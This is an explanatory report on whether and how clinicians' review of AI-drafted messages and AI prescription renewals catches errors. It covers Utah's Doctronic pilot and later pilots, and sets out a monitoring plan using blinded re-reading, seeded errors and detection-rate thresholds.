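In practice, *d* and *f* probably rise and fall together. A doctor who approves every draft unread catches no errors and introduces none, so her review only adds a delay and some false assurance. A doctor who questions more drafts will catch more errors, but she will also introduce errors into more drafts that were right.

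Errors also differ in severity. If the errors that reviewers catch are on average *s* times as harmful as the ones they add, the condition becomes *e* × *d* × *s* = (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the example, review is worth having if *s* is more than about 1.6. The ratio easily exceeds that if reviewers catch dangerous drug interactions and mostly err by deleting a useful sentence.

One rare, severe error can change whether review does more good than harm. Suppose one of the 20 errors could kill a patient and counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. The doctors' 30 per cent chance of catching it is worth 30 ordinary errors, and they also catch about 6 of the other 19. This total benefit of about 36 far outweighs the 10 errors they add, although they would still miss the fatal error seven times out of ten. But if 30 of the 1,000 patients each miss a dose while waiting for approval, and each missed dose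 counts as an ordinary error, the total harm rises to 40 and review again does slightly more harm than good.

A hospital that fails this test doesn't have to drop review altogether. In the earlier example, 1,000 drafted replies contained 50 errors, half of them in the 100 drafts about medicines. Doctors who catch 30 per cent of errors and spoil 1 per cent of correct drafts would fix seven or eight of the medicine drafts and spoil about one. In the other 900 drafts, they would also fix seven or eight but spoil about nine. This hospital should review the drafts about medicines and could consider sending the rest without review.

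### How often reviewers spoil correct outputs

Researchers usually report how many errors reviewers catch, but seldom how many they add. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions but replaced 17.7 per cent of the correct ones with wrong answers. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if more than about 28 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51 per cent.

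These figures do not justify removing radiologists. The experiment used staged suggestions, so it does not measure how often a real product is wrong, and a slightly wrong rating may do the patient no harm. But the experiment shows that *f* can be far higher than 1 per cent when the task requires judgement.

The South Korean study of emergency discharge notes is weaker evidence that physicians made good drafts worse than it is often taken to be. The physicians' edits lowered the average scores for completeness and for correctness (from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5), raised the score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23, and left clinical usefulness almost unchanged. However, the raters saw each draft six times, once with each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers kept only the first rating of each case, edited notes and drafts differed significantly only in conciseness.

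*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* also contains some evidence in favour of review. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six physicians each edited all 50 drafts, producing 300 notes, and all but the least experienced physician removed the false statement. If that was the only error that mattered, the physicians would have had to introduce comparable errors into five of the 294 notes that began without it to cancel out the benefit. The researchers did not count such errors, but nothing in the scores suggests that editing did that much damage.

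Clinicians who make few obvious mistakes can also fail to improve on software. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who worked with the AI scored slightly below the AI alone. But the trial used written cases, which gave the AI every fact that the physicians had.

### What a clinician may know that the software doesn't

A physician in a clinic may know things that nobody typed into the software. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a prescription renewal. He said that a clinician then considers whether the drug is responsible, and that asking AI to make this judgement raises serious concerns.

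This argument is much stronger for review by a clinician who talks to the patient or knows her history than for review by a remote doctor who sees only the software's summary. Ordinary renewals often involve no conversation either, so a fair comparison should not assume that every human prescriber takes a careful history.

Participants in the PHTI workshop expected some patients to insist on speaking to a clinician before changing medicines, and others, who distrust the health system, to prefer dealing with AI directly. Patients can act on either preference only if they know whether a clinician will review their case.

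Professional bodies want physicians to remain involved. In HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own. He thinks that if it does, it should meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight of prescription renewals. Physicians have a professional interest in keeping this work, just as AI companies have a commercial interest in taking it over. But physicians would also have to treat patients if the software went wrong, and their demand for high standards is reasonable whatever their motives.

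### The Utah prescription programme

The dispute in Utah concerns Doctronic, a New York start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend specific rules while a company tests a product. The office's contract with Doctronic is public as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025 for twelve months, with one possible extension.

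A patient first proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The software compares this with the latest prescription data from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

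The software isn't allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. But the contract lists 192 drugs and combinations it can renew, from vitamins to treatments for depression, diabetes and heart failure. The list includes both apixaban and ibuprofen, so the woman with the sore knee could in principle have asked to renew either. If she bought her ibuprofen over the counter and forgot to mention it, the software might renew her apixaban without detecting the interaction, and a physician who read only the software's summary would miss it too.

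Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI agreed with clinicians on the leading diagnosis in 81 per cent of them and on the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. These results were a reason to run a supervised trial but not to remove the supervision, because the company's two founders co-wrote the study and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

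Physician review shrinks in three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out first and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The contract names measures for judging the first stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the AI must show "consistent safety" before the second stage begins, but does not define the phrase. The state and the company could therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

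Published accounts differ on how long each stage lasts. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter rule. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) described a second stage in which the company checks only 10 per cent of cases, which would be much looser.

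Under the contract's version, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug. Even if none of the 250 suffered a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2 per cent. The second stage would lower that limit to about 0.24 per cent, but in that stage patients may take the drugs before anyone reviews the decision.

### Results so far

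In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent, which a second physician then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The table shows these percentages as counts per 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

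| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither physician would have renewed without more information | 22 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician agreed with its caution | 193 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

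If the second physicians were right, the first held up two renewals unnecessarily for every one they held up with good reason. Review would then be worth having if a justified hold prevents more than twice the harm that an unnecessary one causes. This seems likely for most drugs, because an unnecessary hold means a few days' wait or a blood test for the patient. For a blood thinner, a few days without tablets could cause a stroke, so the pharmacy would need a way to supply a few doses in the meantime.

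The results can't show how many of the 655 renewals on which the AI and the physicians agreed were wrong. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, it and the physician could agree on the wrong answer. The state has since begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months. When physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about patients who liked the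 24-hour service and the choice of languages.

News reports and PHTI had described the programme as renewing prescriptions without human oversight or involvement. But physicians still approved every renewal in October 2026, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a report from the Hungarian news site Origo.

### The dispute over the programme

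On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of it only after it began, and argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. Officials refused the next day, reasoning that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That was a fair defence of the pilot as it ran in April, but the board was worried about what would happen after the review stopped, and the pilot exists to find out whether the state can safely stop it.

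Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but the state had announced it. A stronger objection is that the system may change after review is reduced. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. His co-founder hopes to add injectable drugs later. Each change could alter the error rate, so results from the cautious version wouldn't show that the new one is safe. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary on the pilot. The state's AI office wrote that it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

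Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), notes that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company. The contract leaves injured patients free to sue, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard. But the contract protects clinicians who rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deal with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it. The label telling the pharmacist that AI approved the renewal makes this less misleading, but naming only the company would be clearer.

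Officials have been less open about the programme's purpose than about its rules. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore said that the partnership ensures automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". But in the third stage, at least 90 per cent of renewals would go ahead without a clinician's review, so the AI would replace human judgement in those cases. Supporters would do better to acknowledge this and argue that it is justified.

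Utah can waive only its own laws, not federal ones, but the FDA has so far stayed out of the dispute and has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What Utah changed in later pilots

Utah has since approved other services that reduce review in stages, with somewhat different rules.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before prescriptions go out | Review afterwards |
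|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs on a list of about 190 | First 250 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renew drugs, except controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels, including to new patients | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% a month |
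| August AI | Renew about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones | All renewals, until regulators approve a change in writing | All renewals at first |

The Legion figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Legion's pass marks are clearly better than the Doctronic contract because they commit the state before it sees the results. Doctronic would have failed Legion's first stage with 91 per cent agreement, or even with 97 per cent after the second opinion.

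But an agreement rate is a poor test if the physicians don't check properly. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's renewals are wrong and physicians notice 30 per cent of those. They will disagree with 1.5 per cent of the renewals, so the AI passes with 98.5 per cent agreement. If they approved everything unread, it would pass with 100 per cent, so careless review would lead the state to end review sooner. To rule this out, the state could plant known errors among the cases, or have independent physicians interview a sample of patients and decide for themselves.

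Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets AI write first prescriptions. This is probably safer than letting AI renew old ones, though it sounds more radical. The drugs go on the skin, their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who reacts badly can stop using the cream. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, HealthDay reports.

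The state also gave August AI's pilot an outside evaluation, clearer liability terms and better links to patients' health records, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Those links matter because a renewal system that relies on a patient's memory will miss whatever the patient forgets. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require Doctronic to have such access, weighing the benefits of a full record against the fact that prescribers often have little information when they renew a drug.

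A third pilot announced in October, Expect Fitness, extends the same approach beyond drugs. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the pilot's AI assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, which physiotherapists review in the first phase.

### Autonomous treatment of high blood pressure

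Treating high blood pressure is a harder task for AI than renewing a prescription because it involves adjusting the dose, but the benefits could also be larger. PHTI reports that only about one in four American adults with the condition has it under control, although effective drugs are cheap.

Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted to compare autonomous AI with the care patients receive now, not with ideal care. The acceptable error rate would then depend on what care a patient would otherwise get. AI should make no more mistakes than a doctor who already adjusts a patient's drugs every month, but a far less accurate system could pass for a patient who can't get an appointment, because it would only have to be better than no treatment. However, a health system could use its own poor care to justify poor software. Independent evaluators, not the vendor, should assess what care patients would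 otherwise receive.

Workshop participants also discussed minimum safety standards, such as a limit on adverse events beyond which the system must call in a clinician. The standards would tighten if harms increased, and high-risk patients would have extra protection. An AI system would earn independence gradually, as a trainee doctor does. Participants disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients, who face less potential harm, or with patients who have poor access to care and could benefit most.

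Blood pressure treatment suits this gradual approach because a home monitor shows within weeks whether it works, and the readings don't depend on a reviewer's attention. However, the monitor can't detect the kidney damage that some blood pressure drugs can cause, so the system would also have to arrange blood tests.

One proposal would loosen control over updates. A company would show once that its method of adjusting doses is safe, and after that would have to show only that its later products follow the same method. This would spare companies a new trial for every version. But a language model can behave differently after an update even if its written rules stay the same, so regulators would still need to test the new version on old cases and monitor its results.

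Participants suggested that developers may have to accept liability for what their autonomous systems do. This seems right, because a company that tells a hospital nobody needs to check its product is in a much better position than any doctor to prevent the product's errors.

### Conditions for ending review

The Utah pilots limit the harm an unreviewed error can do. Each covers a defined task, and the renewal systems can approve routine requests on their own but must pass doubtful ones to a person. Patients can reach a clinician, and the state can stop the pilots. These are sensible minimum conditions, but they don't show how often the AI is wrong. Before clinician review ends, someone other than the company should measure the error rate by checking the AI's decisions against patients' full records or outcomes.

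The number of cases needed to justify removing clinician review depends on the worst error the AI could make. To show with reasonable confidence that a serious error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 cases without one. A pilot with 250 patients is too small to show this, so it should exclude drugs for which a single mistake could be fatal, or keep physician review for them. Acne creams are therefore a reasonable place to begin, but apixaban is not, because wrongly renewing it can cause a bleed and wrongly refusing it can cause a stroke.

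Clinicians must also be able to discover a mistake while they can still correct it. Reviewing a renewal a week later can help a patient who has a 90-day supply of a drug that harms her slowly, but it is too late to prevent a severe reaction to the first tablet. If the company substantially changes the software or adds new drugs, clinicians should resume full review of the affected cases.

The clinic that uses software to draft replies to patients' messages is far from meeting these conditions. Patients can write about anything, the software may not see their medication lists, and the first sign of a mistake could be a bleed. The clinic could still let the software answer questions about opening hours or parking without a doctor's approval, which would give doctors more time to review clinical messages such as the one about ibuprofen.

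## How can a health system tell that review has stopped working?

A clinic that requires doctors to approve AI-drafted clinical messages can't rely on complaints to learn that the doctors have stopped catching mistakes. A patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen on the clinic's advice may go to an emergency department across town, where nobody knows that software drafted the advice. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm from medical care, but that most clinical AI is invisible to them. The clinic therefore has to look for the errors its doctors miss.

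### What health systems and official guidance measure now

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, the online guide that includes *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, cites a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health care IT executives, and the company Censinet. In that survey, 84 per cent of US health systems had an AI steering committee, but only 10 per cent kept an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. Without an inventory, a committee may not know which tools clinicians have, so it can't find out how they review them.

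These committees mostly examine products before clinicians start using them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, six medical informatics leaders describe their methods. Valley Health System in New Jersey makes vendors answer a questionnaire about bias, retraining and hallucinations. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into three risk levels. WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small pilots among "engaged clinicians", and it has always kept a human between its AI and the patient. None of the six mentions measuring which AI errors human reviewers catch. Engaged clinicians are likely to review more carefully than the colleagues who receive the tool later, so a good result in the pilot may not last.

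In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, jointly issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance advises hospitals to test tools regularly, compare outputs with known values, build a dashboard and report errors to leaders and vendors. It warns that clinicians may rely too much on AI, but none of the monitoring tasks measures whether they do. It also lets hospitals check documentation tools less often than tools that inform clinical decisions. That distinction is doubtful because the next doctor may prescribe from an AI-written discharge summary.

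CHAI followed with governance playbooks in May 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, they include guidance on ensuring that health care providers have the resources they need, such as tools for monitoring a model's performance. *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission announced a voluntary certification on 1 June. The certification's standards include monitoring of "responsible use", according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. That could include clinicians' review, but the certificate covers the organisation and not its individual tools. A hospital could be certified and have an excellent committee while its doctors still send drafts after only a glance.

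AHRQ recommends adding AI categories to incident reports and comparing a tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures. Again, these measures check the software rather than the people reviewing its output.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* comes closer. Users must review and approve a scribe's output before any further action, and hospitals should audit clinical documentation and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An auditor who compared signed notes with recordings of the visits would find errors that reviewers had missed. But unless the auditor also examined the drafts, the hospital couldn't tell whether accurate notes came from good software or good reviewers. NHS England names automation bias as a risk but doesn't suggest a way to measure it. Meanwhile, its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and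 care settings* offers wording for clinicians to use with patients, which says that the clinician will review and edit the notes.

Two chapters of the online guide, neither of them official, give the clearest advice on measuring review. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends tracking how often clinicians override the AI, because a rate near zero may mean that they approve everything. *Clinical Domain* recommends watching how clinicians sign scribes' notes, and says that anyone who signs in under sixty seconds almost certainly hasn't reviewed the draft. It cites no evidence for that threshold, which seems too strict for short notes. The average Melbourne note takes about 45 seconds to read, so a doctor who remembers the visit could read one properly and sign it in under a minute.

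Vendors also count edits and collect ratings. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as an early warning of strange outputs. But ratings and incident reports depend on clinicians noticing errors. If doctors stop reading their drafts, they will press thumbs-down less often, and the software will appear to improve on the dashboard. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) add in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that incident-based reporting systems are poorly suited to detecting gradual decline, and they expect overreliance to develop gradually.

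### Recording what the clinician has to check

The rest of this plan is for an imaginary group of clinics where 30 doctors use AI drafts to answer patients' messages. Its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

The group starts by making the inventory that Joyce and colleagues recommend, which lists each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. It also records how the doctor must check each type of message.

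| Message type | Who decides | Required check | Evidence in the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, parking | The software, once the group has openly approved this | None | None needed |
| Test results | The doctor | The result and earlier results | Doctor opened the results page |
| Medicines | The doctor | Medication list and allergies | Doctor opened the medication list |
| New symptoms | The doctor | Medical history and urgency | Doctor opened the last visit or the problem list |

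Nobody can audit an instruction to "review the draft", but an instruction to "open the medication list before answering a question about medicines" can be audited because opening the list leaves a record. The share of medicine replies for which the doctor opened the list is probably the most useful figure the group can get from its logs. If the group later puts the list on the same screen as the draft, doctors will no longer have to open it and the group will lose this figure. It should still make that change, because helping doctors check the draft is more important than recording that they did.

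### Keeping the draft and watching the logs

In many record systems, the doctor's edits may replace the draft, so the group needs to save the unedited draft alongside the reply the patient received. It should also save the software version and a list of the data the software used. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a sudden change in edits came from the doctors or from a software update. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps each type of data for audit, including user interactions and final outputs.

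Each month, the group calculates each doctor's review time, the share of drafts sent unedited and the share discarded, separately for each message type. Combining message types would hide failures of review, because sending nine in ten parking replies unedited is sensible, but the same rate for replies about medicines would need an explanation.

None of these figures proves much alone, but some combinations are hard to explain if the doctor is reviewing the drafts. The group could count replies about medicines that a doctor sent unedited, within 30 seconds of opening the message, without opening the patient's medication list that day. Thirty seconds is about the minimum time for reading a typical message and its draft. A few such replies may be fine, for example if the doctor saw the patient that morning. If they make up a third of her replies about medicines, someone should ask her how she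 works, starting with how many messages she has to answer.

### Re-reading a random sample

The group has other clinicians check a random sample of replies against the charts to learn how many errors get through. The sample must include replies that were sent unedited. The reviewers see the patient's message, the chart as it stood that day and one version of the reply, but they aren't told who sent it or whether it is the draft or the final text. They might hesitate to criticize a reply if they knew a respected colleague had approved it.

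The group can compare errors in the drafts with those in the final replies to estimate how many errors the software makes, how many the doctors correct and how many they add. Natural errors are scarce, so these estimates can be imprecise. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 errors. If doctors corrected 8 of them, the detection rate is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 22 to 61 per cent.

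The group can find more errors by sampling more heavily where they are common. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 drafts concerned medicines, and these contained half of the errors. A sample of 200 medicine replies and 200 others would contain about 56 errors instead of 20, and about 50 of them would concern medicines. If doctors corrected 20 of those 50, the interval for the share of medicine errors corrected would be about 28 to 54 per cent.

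The group then has to weight the results, because medicine replies make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the messages. If 25 per cent of the medicine drafts and 3 per cent of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 3, or 5.2 per cent. Without the weights it would appear to be 14 per cent.

Reviewers miss errors too, and the group can estimate how many by having two of them read each reply independently. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 36, with 30 in common. The second reviewer therefore found 75 per cent of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer finds 75 per cent of all errors, there are 48 in total, two more than the 46 the pair found. The real total is probably higher, because the two reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

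### Testing with seeded errors

A health system can plant errors to make up for the shortage of natural ones. In a simulation, each doctor works through a test inbox of 40 messages, four of which have a wrong draft. This puts no patient at risk, but the result probably overstates how well doctors catch errors, because they know it is a test and meet errors more often than they do at work.

A live test is more realistic but needs more care. The software occasionally replaces a correct draft with one that contains a known error. The system must block the reply whatever the doctor does with the draft, because a program can't reliably judge whether she has corrected the error. It then tells her about the planted error and shows her the original draft. If each doctor receives two planted errors a month, the group will have 300 after five months, and each doctor will see them too rarely to expect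 them.

The group needs a large number of planted errors because small tests are very imprecise. The table shows the interval when doctors catch a quarter of them.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11–47% |
| 40 | 10 | 14–40% |
| 100 | 25 | 18–34% |
| 300 | 75 | 20–30% |

Forty planted errors are enough to show that a team misses most such errors, because the whole interval for its detection rate lies below 50 per cent. They are too few to rank individual doctors. A doctor who catches 10 of 40 and a colleague who catches 16 of 40 may be equally good. With ten errors each, a ranking would mostly reflect luck. If all 30 doctors had a true detection rate of 50 per cent, one or two of them would still be expected to catch no more than two of their ten, and a manager would probably send them for retraining.

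Even the interval for 300 errors is somewhat too narrow, because it assumes that each error is caught or missed independently of the others. If a tenth of the variation comes from lasting differences between doctors, 300 errors spread over 30 doctors provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 18 to 32 per cent. The group should also plant many different errors, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusually easy or hard ones.

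Doctors may discard a draft without noticing the error planted in it. In several pilots, they ignored about 80 per cent of all drafts, so the group should not count a discarded draft as a detection. It can instead compare how often doctors discard ordinary drafts and drafts with planted errors. If both rates are 80 per cent, doctors are not discarding drafts because of the errors. If they discard 95 per cent of the drafts with planted errors, they are noticing some of the errors.

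The last part of the plan is a short survey that asks the doctors factual questions about the tool, such as whether it can see the medication list and which messages it most often gets wrong. If 20 of the 30 doctors wrongly believe that the software checks for drug interactions, the group has found a likely cause of missed errors and can correct that belief with one email.

### Setting thresholds

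There is no single detection rate that counts as good enough. It depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how many wrong replies the group is prepared to send. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *t* is the share of sent replies that the group will tolerate being wrong, doctors have to catch at least

1 − *t* / *e*

of the errors. The values below are invented to show how much the answer varies.

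| Message type | Drafts that are wrong (*e*) | Wrong replies tolerated (*t*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, parking | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Test results | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Medicines | 25% | 1% | 96% |

Doctors who catch half of all errors catch more than enough for parking questions, just enough for test results and far too few for medicines. The group can act on the last row without running a test. The 96 per cent it requires is well above what doctors have achieved in any of the studies of drafted text, so the group should improve the software or stop using it for medicines, rather than ask its doctors to catch that many errors.

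The group also has to allow for chance. If it requires doctors to catch at least 50 per cent of planted errors and they catch 55 of 100, the true rate could be as low as 45 per cent. Where errors could cause serious harm, the group should continue only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 50 per cent, which would take about 60 catches. If a doctor tries to send a draft that treats a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug, the group should investigate that case immediately, whatever the overall catch rate.

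*Clinical Domain* advises institutions to set thresholds before they deploy a tool, and to decide then what they will do if it crosses them. Doing this in advance matters as much for review as for software, because once doctors depend on the drafts, everyone will be tempted to blame a disappointing detection rate on an unfair test.

### What to do when review fails

The remedy depends on why doctors miss errors. If those with the longest inboxes miss the most, the group should give each doctor fewer messages. At three minutes a message, a doctor with forty messages and an hour free can properly check only half, so someone else has to answer the rest.

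If doctors miss drug interactions because they don't open the medication list, the group can put the list beside the draft. It then has to plant new errors to find out whether the change worked.

Limiting what the software is used for is often the quickest improvement. In the example, turning off drafts for questions about medicines removes half of the wrong drafts but only a tenth of all drafts. Doctors still get drafts for the other messages, where the software is mostly right.

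If the group wants to keep drafts about medicines, it can add a second check by a pharmacist or by conventional software that looks for drug interactions. A doctor who catches 40 per cent of errors and a pharmacist who catches 40 per cent of the rest will together catch 64 per cent. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors, or if the doctor checks less carefully because she knows the pharmacist will check next.

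Sometimes the group will have to withdraw the tool. The Digital Medicine Society recommends giving each model a named steward and a sequence of responses, which starts with pausing the model, then recalibrating it, and finally retiring it. Recalibration can reduce the number of wrong drafts, but it doesn't make anyone read the drafts. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises institutions to rehearse a pause, which may reveal that the fallback needs staff who aren't there at night or at weekends. For drafted messages, the fallback is doctors writing their own replies, which may no longer be manageable at a clinic that has raised its doctors' message quotas because of the software.

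The last option is to accept that the software decides and seek authorisation for it as autonomous AI. A clinic can't do this by changing its own policy, because the maker has to declare that use and support it with evidence. Until then, a clinic with good reason to think its doctors don't review certain replies should stop telling patients that they do. In California, it should also put the AI disclaimer back on those replies, since only reviewed ones are exempt.

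### Objections to monitoring clinicians

Doctors may see these checks as surveillance, with some reason. A manager could also use a log of how long doctors spent on each message to find out who works slowly. If the clinic disciplines doctors for missing planted errors, they will learn to hide their mistakes, including the real ones.

Hospitals already audit access logs to protect patients' data, so the main question is who sees the new figures and what they may do with them. The group could agree with staff representatives, before it starts, to show each doctor her own results and give managers only team results. It would lose little, because individual results are too imprecise to rank people. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to be able to report AI safety events anonymously to an independent body, so that others can learn from them. The same reasoning supports protecting a doctor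 who misses a planted error. But a clinic has to be able to intervene when a doctor sends hundreds of clinical replies, each within two seconds of opening it, because that puts patients at risk.

Doctors can also game the measures, by leaving a message open for longer than they need or by changing "Hi" to "Hello" so that a draft counts as edited. The group can discourage this by using review time and edits only to decide where to look more closely, never as targets. Planted errors are harder to game, because the easiest way to catch one is to read the draft. Doctors may still warn one another about planted errors, so the group should change them often.

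A more serious risk is that a planted error could reach a patient. The block might fail when a doctor replies from her phone, or another program might copy the draft into the chart before she has seen it. The group should begin with simulations and move to live tests only after trying the block on every device and route through which a reply can be sent. It should never alter drafts for urgent messages, because even a short delay could matter. If it can't make the block reliable, it should keep to simulations, even though their results will be somewhat optimistic.

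Cost is the strongest objection to measuring review in small clinics. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) warns that following the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance may require substantial new investment, especially for continuous monitoring, and measuring review adds to that cost. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, says its members struggle with limited data systems, stretched compliance teams and staff turnover.

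This review takes considerable time even for a larger group. If doctors edited half of the 400 sampled replies, reviewers would have 600 different texts to judge. With two reviewers per text and three minutes per reading, that takes 60 hours. In the NYU study, replies that started from a draft took 24 seconds less than replies written from scratch. At that rate, 4,000 drafted replies would save about 27 hours, less than half the time needed to check whether they are safe. The group doesn't need a full sample every quarter, and drafts have other benefits, but a buyer who counts only the doctors' time saved leaves out the many hours spent on review.

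Small clinics that use the same software can share much of this work by using one set of test messages and pooling their results. A clinic that re-reads 50 replies and finds no errors can conclude only that the true error rate is probably below 6 per cent. If ten similar clinics each re-read 50 replies and find none, they can put the limit at about 0.6 per cent, though the pooled figure could hide one clinic with a problem. Chandra Beasley of the South Carolina Primary Health Care Association, quoted by CHAI (2026), says shared services are already typical of the health centres she supports. A clinic that can't manage even this should limit the software to messages where a mistake would do no harm.

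The vendor may control the data a hospital needs to measure review. It may not keep the drafts, may charge for access to them, or may offer only its own dashboard, on which a falling edit rate will look like a success. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to settle responsibility for monitoring during procurement, and to consider contract terms on audit rights, model outputs and local performance data. Before signing, a hospital should ask for every draft, with its software version and timestamps, in a form it can export.

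Small clinics have little bargaining power, as CHCANYS notes, and may not get these terms, but they can run some checks without the vendor. The final replies are in their own records, so they can compare a sample with the charts and count the errors that reached patients. They can also write 40 test messages with draft replies, hide four mistakes in the drafts, and count how many their doctors catch while clearing the inbox.
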